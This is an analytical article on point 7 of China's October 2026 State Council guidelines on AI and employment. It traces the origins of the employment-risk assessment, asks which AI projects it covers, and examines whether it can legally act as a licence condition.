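# Employment-risk assessments of AI projects under China's October 2026 State Council guidelines

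## What do the guidelines say, and where did the assessment come from?

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. Point 7 tells ministries and provinces to start estimating the harm that certain AI projects may do to jobs, using an employment-risk assessment (就业风险评估) for each project. The assessment accompanies a project's official review if the project belongs to the "market-access field", which probably means the fields where the state controls who may enter, and could cause a relatively large shock to employment. AI projects in other fields are assessed "in light of actual conditions".

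The paragraph is three sentences long. It doesn't specify who should carry out the assessment, what method to use, how big a shock counts as "relatively large", or what should happen to a project that fares badly. Journalists and lawyers have had to infer these details. The firmest evidence is the Chinese text and the older policy documents that much of its wording comes from.

### A document from the cabinet's secretariat

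The State Council, headed by the premier, is the executive branch of the Chinese state. Its General Office is a secretariat that prepares the council's documents and circulates them to the rest of the government. The financial news outlet Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) reproduces the full text of the guidelines, which are number 29 in the General Office's 2026 series. They are dated 16 October and were published a week later. Their title translates roughly as "Opinions on adapting to the development of AI technology and helping to build an employment-friendly mode of development".

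In the opening paragraph, the General Office writes that it is issuing the guidelines with the consent of the State Council, China's cabinet. The General Office is the cabinet's secretariat, and it signed the guidelines itself. The State Council issued the August 2025 "AI+" opinion, the national plan for spreading AI through the economy, in its own name, so the 2026 guidelines rank a step below that document.

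An "opinion" (意见) is a common type of Chinese policy document in which a higher authority tells lower ones how to handle an issue. The General Office addressed this one to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and centrally run municipalities, and to all ministries, commissions and agencies under the State Council. It is not addressed to companies, so anything a port operator or a taxi firm eventually has to do will come through the rules and decisions of those bodies. OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, a trade-press commentary with a hostile tone toward Beijing, described State Council opinions as "directive roadmaps" with which everyone from ministries to enterprises must comply. "Everyone" is probably too strong, but provinces do act on opinions. Hunan had its own implementing plan for the "AI+" opinion by October 2025, about two months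 after publication, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI on employment*. Whether an opinion can bind someone who applies for a licence is a separate legal question.

The closing paragraph gives two groups of departments the job of coordinating the guidelines as a whole and pushing the measures into effect. The human-resources departments are the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and its local counterparts, which run employment policy, including training, unemployment benefits and job placement. The development and reform departments are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and its local counterparts, which handle economic planning, investment approval and market-access rules. The NDRC also promotes AI. The China analyst Matt Sheehan reported in spring 2026 that China's leaders had made it the coordinator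 for AI policy in 2023 or 2024, though he was unsure whether it does this work itself or through a small committee (*China is getting worried about AI & jobs*). The closing paragraph does not make either group of departments the assessor under point 7.

The guidelines contain 18 numbered tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's English summary on the government's website, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Tasks 1 to 4 promote new work through jobs in AI's core industries and in supporting trades such as data labelling, help for small firms and start-ups, and new official occupations such as AI trainer. Tasks 5 to 7 concern how existing industries adopt AI, and tasks 8 and 9 cover education and training. Under tasks 10 to 12, officials are to support workers displaced by AI and to use AI in employment services, for example to match people with benefits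 they qualify for. Tasks 13 to 15 cover labour rights where people work alongside machines, social insurance for gig workers, and income distribution. Tasks 16 to 18 call for monitoring and early warning, research into AI's effects on employment, and contingency plans that treat AI as one possible cause of large-scale unemployment.

Only about a third of the 18 tasks mainly address job losses. The rest promote AI or related jobs and skills, and the General Office says the overall aim is development that combines technical progress with employment. This context suggests that point 7 may not be intended to slow automation.

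### Point 7, sentence by sentence

Point 7 is the last in the part on an employment-friendly path for AI upgrading. Point 5 calls for more human-machine collaboration in traditional industries. To slow the loss of jobs to AI, point 6 gives priority to using AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and calls for caution about the scope, force and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. It also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period" of advance notice and help with finding new work. The heading of point 7 uses the verb "establish" (建立). Four months earlier, the State Council had used a different verb, "improve" or "complete" (健全), for the older and more general mechanism of employment-impact assessment. The choice suggests that the drafters saw the AI mechanism as something still to build.

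The first sentence sets officials the general aim of comprehensively assessing how AI applications affect employment and steering "innovation resources" toward areas with great potential for creating jobs. The word for "affect" (影响) covers gains as well as losses. The document does not define "innovation resources", but the term probably refers to money such as the two state funds mentioned in point 3, one for venture capital and one for the AI industry. This first sentence does not mention individual projects or a procedure, and it reads as industrial policy to favour uses of AI that create work.

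The second sentence sets out the procedure. It applies to AI application-scenario projects (人工智能应用场景项目), which put AI to use in a particular setting such as a port, a hospital or a taxi fleet. If a project involves the market-access field and could cause a shock to employment, an employment-risk assessment is to take place "simultaneously" with review. The Chinese term for review, 评审, means an official or expert evaluation of a project and differs from the terms for a licence (许可) or an approval (审批). The sentence therefore fixes when the assessment happens but leaves open how much it counts in the decision.

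The second condition is slightly circular. A project needs an assessment if it *may* cause a relatively large shock, so somebody has to make an initial judgment about the likely job losses before anyone has assessed them. Environmental regulators in many countries handle the same problem by screening projects first, using lists of project types or size thresholds, but Point 7 includes neither.

The sentence ends with an instruction that the "relevant departments" must coordinate employment support for people who have to change jobs or occupations. This is the only place in point 7 where the drafters used the word 要, "must" or "are to". The assessment is still mandatory without it, since Chinese policy prose routinely gives orders with a bare verb. A more important omission is that the sentence doesn't identify who must carry out the assessment, even as vaguely as it identifies the departments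 responsible for support. The drafters also seem to have expected some projects that threaten many jobs to go ahead, since officials would have no displaced workers to help if every such project failed its review. That is an inference, and the text contains no rule either way.

The third sentence covers AI application-scenario projects in all other fields, for which officials are to carry out employment-risk assessments "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际). This stock phrase of Chinese administration lets the officials who carry out the assessments decide how, and in practice how often, to do them. Oddly, the sentence is broader than the one before it, because it drops the condition about a large shock. Read literally, it covers a restaurant chain's automated ordering system as well as a fully automated warehouse, though officials are unlikely to assess every such system. It also drops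 the reference to review, presumably because many projects outside the market-access field never undergo one.

Neither the second sentence nor the third covers a project in the market-access field that poses little threat to jobs. The second requires a possible large shock, and the third applies only to other fields. The most likely explanation is that the drafters saw no need to assess such projects, but then it is hard to see why the third sentence should cover similar projects in other fields.

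The official summary leaves out most of this. Xinhua's English version describes point 7 only as a mechanism "to assess employment risks associated with AI adoption", and doesn't mention market access, review or the difference between the two groups of projects. Yicai's digest at the head of the Chinese text is just as short.

### How the wording developed

The idea that officials should assess a project's effect on employment predates the current concern about AI. The State Council's opinion on jobs and entrepreneurship, *国务院关于进一步做好新形势下就业创业工作的意见* (2015), called for one mechanism to evaluate how macroeconomic policy affects employment and another to assess how many jobs public investment and major projects create. The project assessment was concerned with job gains, not yet with job losses. Other things being equal, projects that created more and better jobs were to have priority.

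That changed in September 2024, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on the "employment-first strategy". Guo (2024), in *Gov’t Steps In to Boost China's Jobs Market for First Time*, described it as the first intervention of its kind in nearly 22 years. The relevant sentence appears in a Xinhua report reprinted in Beihai Library's *信息参考*. When authorities make major policies, decide on major projects or settle where major industries should go, they must "simultaneously carry out" (同步开展) assessments of job creation and unemployment risk. The Party and the State Council thus added the risk of job losses to the earlier count of job gains, and required the assessment to take place alongside the decision. The same phrase appears in the second sentence of point 7.

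Xinhua reported on the opinion rather than printing it, but there is good reason to trust the wording. The identical sentence appears in *怀柔区关于促进高质量充分就业、建设就业友好型城市的实施意见*, a draft that Beijing's Huairou District released for comment in July 2026. Nearly two years after the central opinion, the district was still copying the sentence unchanged, and the sentence does not specify who would do the assessing or how.

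The 2024 sentence was not specifically about AI. Separately, the same opinion asked officials to respond actively to the effects of emerging technologies such as AI on employment, as China Daily's *Implement policy measures fast to ensure jobs* (2024) noted. Chen Yun, who heads employment research at a Chinese institute for labour and social security, told Xinhua that the opinion's measures were meant to build an "employment-friendly mode of development". The opinion brought that phrase into wider use, and it appeared in the title of the guidelines two years later.

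The first document to link AI with employment-risk assessment was the State Council's "AI+" opinion, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), dated 21 August 2025 and published five days later. The opinion is a plan for rapid adoption. It aims for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. One sentence, in a passage on working life, addresses the danger to jobs. It calls for stronger employment-risk assessment of AI applications, for steering innovation resources toward areas with great potential for job creation, and for reducing the shock to employment. The middle clause is the direct source of the first sentence of point 7 in the 2026 guidelines, which differs by one character, using "aspects" (方面) instead of "directions" (方向).

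Translators disagreed about what the 2025 sentence meant because the Chinese runs the nouns for AI, application, employment, risk and assessment together without a particle to show which belongs to which. In the English version of State Council (2025) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the cabinet wants to "strengthen the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which makes AI the tool officials use. Sheehan translated the same words as "employment risk assessments related to AI applications", so that AI is what officials assess. Point 7 confirms Sheehan's reading, since its first sentence has officials assess the effect of AI applications on employment and its grammar allows no other interpretation.

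Official statements in autumn 2025 mostly endorsed earlier proposals rather than adding new content. Hunan's plan repeated the call for employment-risk assessments of AI. The Party's Central Committee called for better employment-impact assessment and early warning at its Fourth Plenum. Gong Piming, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, took up that call in an article of 14 November that Geopolitechs translated. He wrote that China's systems for monitoring, assessing and warning of job displacement by AI were not yet well established, and that coordination between departments was incomplete. This admission from within the NDRC's own research network suggests that the 2025 sentence about assessments had not yet been put into practice much.

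On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that it was drafting a document on AI's impact on the job market (Li Lei, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). The announcement matters because it promised a separate document on a subject that earlier documents had covered in a sentence or two, though it contributed nothing to the wording of the assessment. The ministry's other plans for the year soon followed. The State Council Leading Group on Employment Promotion and Labor Protection, an inter-ministerial body, issued its *Action Plan for Stabilizing, Expanding and Improving the Quality of Jobs* (2026) on 30 April, and the new five-year employment plan came out in June. The October guidelines are very probably the AI document that the ministry had promised, although the General Office issued them. This has a practical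 advantage, because a ministry has little power to instruct other ministries and point 7 depends on reviews that many departments carry out.

The June plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), sets employment policy for 2026 to 2030. The State Council signed it on 11 June and published it on 17 June, according to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority*. Its third point expands the general employment-impact assessment (就业影响评估). Officials should be cautious about policies that clearly shrink employment, and should assess major policies, major projects and industrial siting more rigorously. The number of jobs a project supports becomes an important consideration in decisions on investment projects. The plan also adds a requirement that authorities track changes in hiring, jobs gained and lost, and the risk of unemployment during and after implementation,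 and adjust policies and projects already under way. Ouyang Jun, a professor quoted by Caixin Global, called the mechanism a "very significant signal" and warned that it could conflict with other policy goals.

The June plan covers AI separately from this mechanism. Its point on AI and employment is about creating work. Much later, in a chapter on monitoring, the cabinet asks for better systems to warn of job risks from AI and deal with them. The Next Web observed that the plan announces nothing that yet exists and "explores" far more than it builds.

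In June 2026, China still had a general procedure for assessing how major projects affect jobs and a separate intention to monitor how AI affects them. Point 7 combines the two. It takes the assessment that accompanies a decision from the 2024 opinion, and the focus on AI applications from the "AI+" opinion. The market-access field, the review and the threshold of a relatively large shock have no counterpart in the corresponding passages of the earlier documents. The unit of assessment is also new. The older mechanism covers "major" projects, which would probably not include a chatbot for a city's public services, whereas an AI application-scenario project can be any size. Point 7 does not include follow-up after the decision, although the June plan had just introduced it for other projects.

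Sheehan sees this gradual build-up as part of a pattern in which Chinese regulators often return to a subject several times and become more precise each time. At first he took the 2025 sentence on assessments for vague talk that nobody would implement. He changed his mind a few months later, when a standards body finalised a national standard with high-level guidance on assessing the employment impact of generative AI. His example of the pattern is the duty to label AI-generated content, which first appeared in a regulation in autumn 2021 with little enforcement and reached its final form only in autumn 2025. If the assessments follow the same course, more detailed rules will come, though perhaps not soon. But one precedent is weak support for a forecast, and labelling was easier to specify because a regulator can see whether a label is there, while the number of jobs a project will eliminate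 is always an estimate.

### Why jobs became urgent

Premier Li Qiang (2026), in *政府工作报告*, the government's annual work report, put average urban unemployment in 2025 at 5.2 per cent and new urban jobs at 12.67 million, headline figures that do not suggest a crisis. According to Caixin Global, the State Council undertook in the June plan to keep the annual average below 5.5 per cent through 2030, so the government still has some room. Unlike the previous five-year plan, the June plan sets no numerical target for new urban jobs over the period.

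Young people have done much worse than the average. In August 2024, the month before the employment-first opinion, unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students was 18.8 per cent, according to China Daily. *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* has a chapter on university graduates. The State Council wants state-owned companies to keep up their graduate recruitment and a million-place internship scheme for young people. It also wants graduates' success in finding work to become an important basis for deciding which degree subjects universities offer and how many students they admit. People already in work have also struggled. Sheehan writes that after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, the promised recovery never fully reached ordinary wage earners, and people with jobs saw pay cuts and stalled promotions.

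AI is spreading quickly through China's labour market. By the end of 2025, more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted it, according to official figures cited by Xinhua. The country's workforce exceeds 700 million people, and The Next Web puts the number in flexible employment at around 320 million for 2026. Many of them are drivers or delivery workers, jobs that companies are trying to automate.

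The best evidence that policy specialists changed their minds comes from two surveys by Sheehan. He had about 12 Chinese experts who inform government regulation and company policy rank seven AI-related risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. The effect on jobs came sixth in early 2024. In early 2026 it came second, almost tied with misinformation for first and far ahead of the other five. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". The groups were tiny, he notes selection bias, and participants may not have revealed what they really think. The change would mean little on its own, but it carries more weight because official documents moved in the same direction over those two years, from the general sentence of 2024 to a dedicated set of guidelines.

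Sheehan sees a turning point in Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu was rolling out driverless taxis in 2024. In late June a local taxi firm published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, though most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps. A couple of weeks later one of Baidu's cars hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who escaped serious injury, and the argument about robots and livelihoods became a leading topic on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking cars and cancelling at the last minute, but he could find no record of it. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy told him independently that the episode made officials take job displacement, and the public's fear of it, seriously. He admits that the reaction seems out of proportion to the event, and attributes it to the Party's close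 watch for collective action over economic grievances and for anger online.

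## Which AI projects have to be assessed?

The stricter of the two duties in point 7, assessment alongside review, applies to AI application-scenario projects that belong to the market-access field and could cause a relatively large shock to employment. A fleet of driverless taxis like Baidu's is probably the clearest case of what the drafters had in mind, because running taxis requires a licence and every car takes fares that a driver might have had. Most projects are harder to classify. The General Office did not define "application-scenario project", "market-access field" or "relatively large shock", though other Chinese policies had already used the first two terms.

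The guidelines contain no category of "high-impact AI projects". The phrase is journalists' shorthand. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) uses it for the projects whose job risks officials are to assess before approval. The stricter duty applies only in the market-access field, however high a project's impact, and the weaker duty for other fields can cover even low-impact projects. The General Office did not limit either duty to industry, so point 7 applies to shops, schools and government offices as much as to factories.

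### Scenarios and projects

"Scenario" (场景) is a term of Chinese technology policy. In November 2025 the General Office published an opinion (No. 37 of 2025) on opening more scenarios to new technology. It defined them as "specific situations for the testing of new technologies, products and business models", according to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025), and named 22 fields in which officials should develop them. For example, a city might let companies try their products on a stretch of road, in a hospital or at a port, which gives the companies a first customer and the city some experience of the technology. The full Chinese definition, quoted in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *以场景之势 聚创新之力* (2026), is wider than Xinhua's summary. It also includes testing supporting infrastructure and the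 rules and policies that a new product needs.

Adding the word "project" narrows this considerably. In January 2026 Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization invited organisations to submit "application-scenario projects" in AI and other new fields (*关于征集本市标志性重大应用场景项目的通知*). Each needed a lead organisation and a description of its area, timetable and investment. The commission ruled out repackaged old projects, ideas with no real plan to carry them out, and facilities without any management system or standards. It promised to nominate the best for a national selection, and in March the NDRC and three other departments began looking for 100 landmark projects across the country. In a similar scheme for the energy sector, the National Energy Administration (2026) had experts list 51 AI scenarios, such as generating and evaluating plans for the power grid, and then invited energy companies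 to apply with pilot projects (*关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知*).

In this usage, an application-scenario project is a planned undertaking that someone has submitted to the authorities. This meaning fits point 7 well, because officials who choose among applicants need some kind of review. It would also mean that the assessment adds to existing practice. On Shanghai's form, applicants state how many people they employ and how many of them work in research, but there is no question about jobs the project might eliminate.

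Other official documents use the word "scenario" more loosely. In the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022), six government bodies encouraged companies in many industries to develop uses for AI, which they called scenarios. A Guangdong office that coordinates AI policy published *“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）* (2025), a list of 30 types of scenario in manufacturing, education, medicine and safety. One type is using AI to adjust production settings in electronics factories, which a private company can do on its own premises without any public trial. Private ownership doesn't exclude a project under the narrower usage either. When Shenzhen's Bao'an district published its scenarios, companies supplied 220 of them and the government led another 288, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

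A company's private purchase of AI software probably would not count by itself. A firm that subscribes to a chatbot for its accounts department is not testing anything in the sense of the November 2025 opinion, and it submits no plan for officials, who in most cases would never hear of the purchase. The chatbot probably would count if the firm entered it in a city's scenario programme to get publicity or a subsidy. Under the looser usage, the purchase alone would count and the third sentence of point 7 would cover it, but the phrase "in light of actual conditions" gives local officials an easy reason not to act. The narrower usage seems more likely to prevail, if only because it produces a list of projects that someone could feasibly assess. Its awkward consequence is that two companies could replace the same number of clerks with the same software, and only the one that had asked the government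 for help would face an assessment.

Many of the assessed projects would then be public ones. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 38 per cent of China's urban digital scenarios are in public services and 31 per cent are in city governance. These figures include technologies other than AI, but they suggest the typical sponsor could be a city department rather than a manufacturer.

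### Two readings of the market-access field

The obvious place to look for market-access fields is the Market Access Negative List, the national catalogue of business activities that the state prohibits or allows only with permission. The NDRC publishes it jointly with the Ministry of Commerce and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The current edition, published on 24 April 2025, has 106 items, 11 fewer than the 2022 edition, according to Xinhua's *China publishes new version of market access negative list* (2025).

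The official explanation in NDRC's *市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）* (2025) divides the items on the list into two types. Nobody may enter a prohibited activity, and the authorities must refuse any application. One such activity, listed in Xinyang government's *市场准入负面清单（2025年版）（发改委事项摘录）* (2025), is investment in technologies that national industrial policy has marked for elimination. A permission-required activity, such as mining, is open to any company that meets published conditions and follows the set procedure. Nearly all the items are of this second type, so Xinhua's description of the list as a catalogue of fields that are "off-limits" to companies is misleading. In the 2022 edition only 6 of the 117 items were prohibitions, according to NDRC's *关于《市场准入负面清单（2022 年版）》有关情况的说明* (2022). The 2025 edition has only 11 fewer items, so the proportions are unlikely to have changed much. Any company may enter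 a business that isn't on the list, on equal terms with all others. It still has to register, but Xinyang government's *上天梯《市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）》政策解读* explains that it needs no entry permit.

On the first reading, a market-access field is one where entry requires permission under the list. Prohibited activities are excluded because they produce no projects to assess. Most Chinese officials would probably understand the term this way, because the list is national and public, and the NDRC, which maintains it, is one of the bodies coordinating the guidelines.

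This reading still leaves unclear whether the guidelines mean the list's broad industry headings or the particular activities under them. The Shantou government's *市场准入负面清单（2025年版）* (2025), a local extract, has a heading for wholesale and retail trade, but the licence it gives there is for supplying bonded fuel to ships on international routes, which an ordinary supermarket doesn't need. If the drafters meant whole headings, much of the economy would belong to the market-access field, and few "other fields" would remain for the third sentence to cover. It makes more sense to ask whether the particular activity needs permission.

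The NDRC also leaves several kinds of rule off the list, including rules that apply after a business has entered the market, professional qualifications for individuals, and filing requirements (备案), under which a company notifies the authorities of its plans. Officials may not use filing requirements as disguised licences. A company can therefore deal with regulators often without being in a market-access field.

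The second reading starts from the state's effort to open new sectors. The 2025 list partly carries out a 2024 Communist Party decision to improve market access for "new business forms and new fields", as the Xinyang government notes, and some places have special measures that relax the usual entry rules. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Guangdong's business-environment plan provides for such measures in Nansha, Shenzhen and Hengqin. The same plan supports road tests of connected vehicles and better market access for drones and other low-altitude aviation. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市 2026 年优化市场化营商环境工作方案* lists commercial driverless vehicles under market-access services. Chongqing's municipal government connects the two policies most directly. Its plan for carrying out the November 2025 opinion, *重庆市加快场景培育和开放推动新场景大规模应用行动方案* (2026), calls in a single sentence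 for better market-access rules for new sectors and easier access for scenarios.

If the drafters were thinking of this policy, the market-access field would mean new sectors such as driverless transport and drone delivery, where officials are still deciding whom to let in and on what terms. This reading explains why point 7 combines market access with application scenarios, which otherwise looks odd, but the evidence for it is thin. Shenzhen's heading also covers company registration and the address codes that shops in parks and museums need for a business licence, so it is weak evidence that "market access" has a special meaning. Special measures also exist only in certain places, while the General Office addressed the guidelines to every province.

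The list is the better guide for now. The choice makes no difference for driverless taxis, which need a licence and also belong to a new sector. But the second reading would mostly leave out older licensed activities that are adopting AI, such as road haulage or hospital care.

The second sentence is also grammatically ambiguous, because its first character, 对, can mean "as regards" or "to". The sentence is usually read as covering projects in the market-access field that may cause a shock. This reading is very probably right, because the third sentence also begins with 对, which can only mean "as regards" there. On the other reading, the second sentence covers projects in any field that may cause a shock *to* the market-access field. An app from an unlicensed software company could then qualify if it took work away from licensed hauliers.

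### How large is a "relatively large" shock?

The General Office did not specify how many jobs, what share of a workforce or how large a rise in local unemployment would count as a relatively large shock (较大就业冲击). The drafters probably meant a smaller event than the "large-scale" unemployment (规模性失业) in task 18, since they used a different expression in point 7.

Local officials who want a numerical threshold could take one from employment law. Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law sets rules for employers that plan to dismiss 20 or more people, or a smaller number that makes up at least 10 per cent of their staff. They must explain the situation to the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead and report their plan to the labour authorities. The percentage matters only for firms with fewer than 200 employees, because 10 per cent of a larger workforce is at least 20 people. Twenty jobs would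 be a very low threshold for a "relatively large" shock, and a city that adopted it would have to assess a great many projects.

Another possible threshold comes from unemployment insurance. The government refunds part of a firm's contributions if it avoids heavy layoffs. The 2024 rules set the limit at 5.5 per cent of staff, or 20 per cent for firms with no more than 30 insured workers. One advantage of this measure is that officials already calculate it.

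Both figures are weak because they count only the people an employer dismisses from its own staff. A driverless taxi company dismisses no drivers, because the drivers who lose fares work for other firms or for themselves. The project that alarmed Wuhan would therefore count as causing no shock under a test modelled on Article 41. A firm can also cut posts without dismissals, by not replacing people who leave. Zhang Ying (2026), in *人工智能就业风险审查*, a legal commentary on the guidelines, describes a team of ten whose work three people can do with AI, so the job still exists but most of the posts disappear. A useful threshold would have to count posts lost anywhere because of the project, which requires a proper estimate as well as a check of the company's payroll.

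The effect of job losses also depends on where they happen. Losing 400 jobs would have little effect on Shanghai but could be a crisis for a county town with one large employer. This is a reason to let provinces or cities set their own thresholds, and point 7 does not prevent them from doing so. The drawback is that a company could need an assessment for a project in one province but not for an identical project in a neighbouring one.

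### Four invented projects

The table applies these tests to four imaginary projects, on the assumption that the market-access field means activities that require permission under the list.

| Project | Market-access field? | Relatively large shock? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs 500 driverless taxis in one city | Yes | Probably | Assessment alongside review |
| A hospital uses AI to help diagnose disease from chest scans | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps no assessment |
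| A retailer's AI does the work of 300 of its 400 customer-service staff | Probably not | Depends on the place | Assessment "in light of actual conditions", if it is a scenario project at all |
| A garment factory with 1,000 workers installs AI-guided robots and needs 400 fewer people | Probably not | Probably | Assessment "in light of actual conditions" |

The taxi fleet easily passes the market-access test, since the Shantou government extract includes both a licence to run taxis and a permit for each vehicle. It is less clear whether the fleet is large enough. Baidu's service was handling 250,000 orders a week in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. If we roughly assume that a full-time driver completes 100 to 150 trips a week, that equals the work of about 1,700 to 2,500 drivers, spread over several cities. A fleet of 500 cars in one city would probably count as a relatively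 large shock. But an operator could start with 50 cars and add another 50 every few months, and each step might look harmless. Point 7 has no rule for adding up the stages of one project or the fleets of competing companies.

The hospital is the strangest case. Chinese hospitals need a licence to operate, so hospital care looks like a market-access field. Yet this hospital already has its licence, and the rules for a new diagnostic tool apply after entry. The NDRC keeps rules of that kind off the list. If officials decide that the field is what counts, and that the hospital belongs to it, they would then ask about the shock to jobs. Software that helps doctors read scans may change their work without removing many posts. In that case, neither the second nor the third sentence would cover the project, and the hospital would not need an assessment, while a shop with an equally harmless tool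 might need one. A sensible official would probably treat the two alike.

The main uncertainty about the retailer is whether its system counts as an application-scenario project. If the company just buys the software, perhaps nobody outside the company will review the decision, even though 300 people could lose their work. If it installs the same system as part of a city programme for smart shopping districts, which Chongqing's plan promotes, the project clearly qualifies. It would still come under the weaker duty, because ordinary retailing requires no entry permit.

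The garment factory shows that the number of jobs at stake has little to do with which of the two duties applies. It is the only one of the four projects that removes 400 posts from a single workplace, and garment-making is the kind of labour-intensive industry in which point 6 calls for caution. Huang reports in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that the State Council's June plan also gives priority to stable employment in such industries. But making clothes needs no permission under the list, so the factory gets the weaker duty. The likely reason is that officials have an occasion to ask about jobs where the state already controls entry, but may have none when a factory re-equips itself.

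How local officials interpret "actual conditions" will therefore matter a lot for factories, and those officials are under pressure from two sides. Eight central bodies, including the NDRC, are promoting AI in factories through the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). An official who wants new investment can cite that initiative, and one who fears layoffs can cite point 6. The factory might also argue that its robots aren't AI. The General Office did not define AI, and a sewing robot that recognises fabric through a camera is hard to distinguish from one that repeats a fixed movement. If the robots counted as ordinary automation, point 7 would not apply, even if the same 400 people lost their jobs.

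## Is the assessment a condition for a licence or approval?

In the present wording of point 7, the General Office does not make a good result a condition for any licence or approval, and a document of this rank cannot legally create a new licence. Officials can still consider the assessment in decisions they already have the power to make. How much that matters depends on the project. A city can cancel an AI system it is paying for because too many clerks would lose their jobs, but officials have almost no legal means of stopping a private factory that only has to notify them of its plans.

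### What the press reported

Some news reports present the assessment as a condition for approval. Zhang and Fan wrote in Caixin Global on 2 November that officials are "to assess job risks before approving high-impact AI projects". The headline of *China estabelece avaliação de riscos ao emprego para aprovação de projetos* (2026), a weekly column of news from China in the Brazilian outlet Brasil de Fato, translates as "China establishes employment-risk assessment for approval of artificial-intelligence projects".

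The Chinese text, which Yicai published in full, supports only a weaker claim. Officials are to make the assessment "at the time of review" (在评审时). The guidelines don't use the usual words for a licence (许可), an administrative approval (审批) or the approval of a private investment (核准). The word for review appears once more, in point 4, where it refers to evaluating candidates for professional titles, which is also a judgment by experts rather than a permission.

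Zhang and Fan's wording is defensible if it describes only timing. When a project needs approval, the review normally comes first, so an assessment made during the review also comes before the approval. But a reader could easily conclude that the approval depends on the assessment's result, or that every reviewed project needs an approval. Some reviews don't decide whether a project may proceed. For example, a panel may review entries to pick the ten best for a city's AI programme, but the projects it doesn't pick don't need its permission to go ahead.

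Other coverage gave the assessments as little weight as Xinhua's summary did, or less. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) covers advance notice to workers, retraining, unemployment benefits and the misuse of algorithms, but does not mention the assessments.

The NDRC, which handles investment approval, could have clarified this at a press conference on 3 November. According to Zhu Yanran's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke there about the risk that AI will replace workers. Wang promised better monitoring, early warning and social insurance, and a guide that classifies application scenarios. Zhu's report mentions no new condition for approval. This is weak evidence that there is none, since officials leave many things out of press conferences, but a new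 condition for investors would have been worth mentioning.

Point 7 doesn't mention industry, and most factories need no entry licence, so there is little reason to read the point as tying the assessments to licences for industrial AI projects in particular.

### Who may create a licence

In Chinese administration, "approval" is a wider term than "licence", as the Peking University law professor Shen Kui explains in *解困行政审批改革的新路径* (2014), an article on the long campaign to cut red tape. Licences have their own statute, the Administrative Licensing Law, which the Standing Committee of China's national legislature revised in 2019 (*中华人民共和国行政许可法（2019修订）*). Article 2 defines a licence as an authority's permission for an applicant to carry out a specific activity, after the authority has examined the application according to law.

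To stop officials from creating licences at will, the legislature limited the kinds of document that can create one. A national law can create a licence. Where no law exists, the State Council can do so by administrative regulation or, when necessary, by formal decision. Local people's congresses can create licences through local regulations if no national law or administrative regulation covers the matter. A provincial government can introduce a temporary licence, which lapses after a year unless the local congress adopts it. Under Article 17, no other kind of official document can create a licence.

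The State Council has used its power to create licences by decision, but in a very different form from point 7. When the law took effect in 2004, the council issued Order No. 412, which listed 500 existing approvals it wanted to keep, including taxi licences, and named the authority responsible for each. In *国务院关于取消和调整一批行政审批项目等事项的决定* (2014), the council abolished some of these approvals, including one for banks that traded government bonds over the counter, and cited Order No. 412 as their legal basis. Where an approval rested on a law, the council instead undertook to ask the legislature to amend that law.

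The guidelines are an opinion from the General Office, so Article 17 bars them from creating a licence. The State Council's consent to their publication does not amount to a decision to set one up, because such a decision would at least need to identify the activity and the authority in charge.

Officials have a little more room to add the assessment to an existing licence instead. Under Article 16 of the Administrative Licensing Law, even regulations that fill in the details of an existing licence may not add conditions that conflict with the higher-ranking law. Article 38 requires the authority to grant a licence to any applicant who meets the legal conditions. Article 5 prohibits officials from applying unpublished rules, so a city couldn't turn down an applicant on the basis of an internal limit on job losses.

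The same article forbids "people who take part in expert review" (参与专家评审等的人员) from disclosing applicants' trade secrets. Point 7 uses the same word for "review", 评审. A review can thus be one stage of a licensing procedure, and the assessment can take place within that procedure without becoming a condition for the licence.

### A project that needs a licence

The company with 500 driverless taxis applies to the city's transport authority, officials or outside experts review the application, and the authority then decides. The assessment is part of that review. If the assessors conclude that 2,000 drivers will lose much of their income, but the company meets every published condition, the authority still has to grant the licence. An official who refused only because of the drivers would have a weak case in court.

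Taxi licensing gives officials other ways to act on the result. National rules let cities decide how many street-hailing taxis they want, taking supply and demand into account. The Ministry of Transport's 2023 trial guide allowed fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff only if the city government agreed, and only in areas the city designated. A city could therefore respond to a bad assessment by starting with 100 cars, or by keeping them away from the railway station where most drivers wait for fares. Neither step would formally make the assessment a condition of the licence, though the difference might be small for the company.

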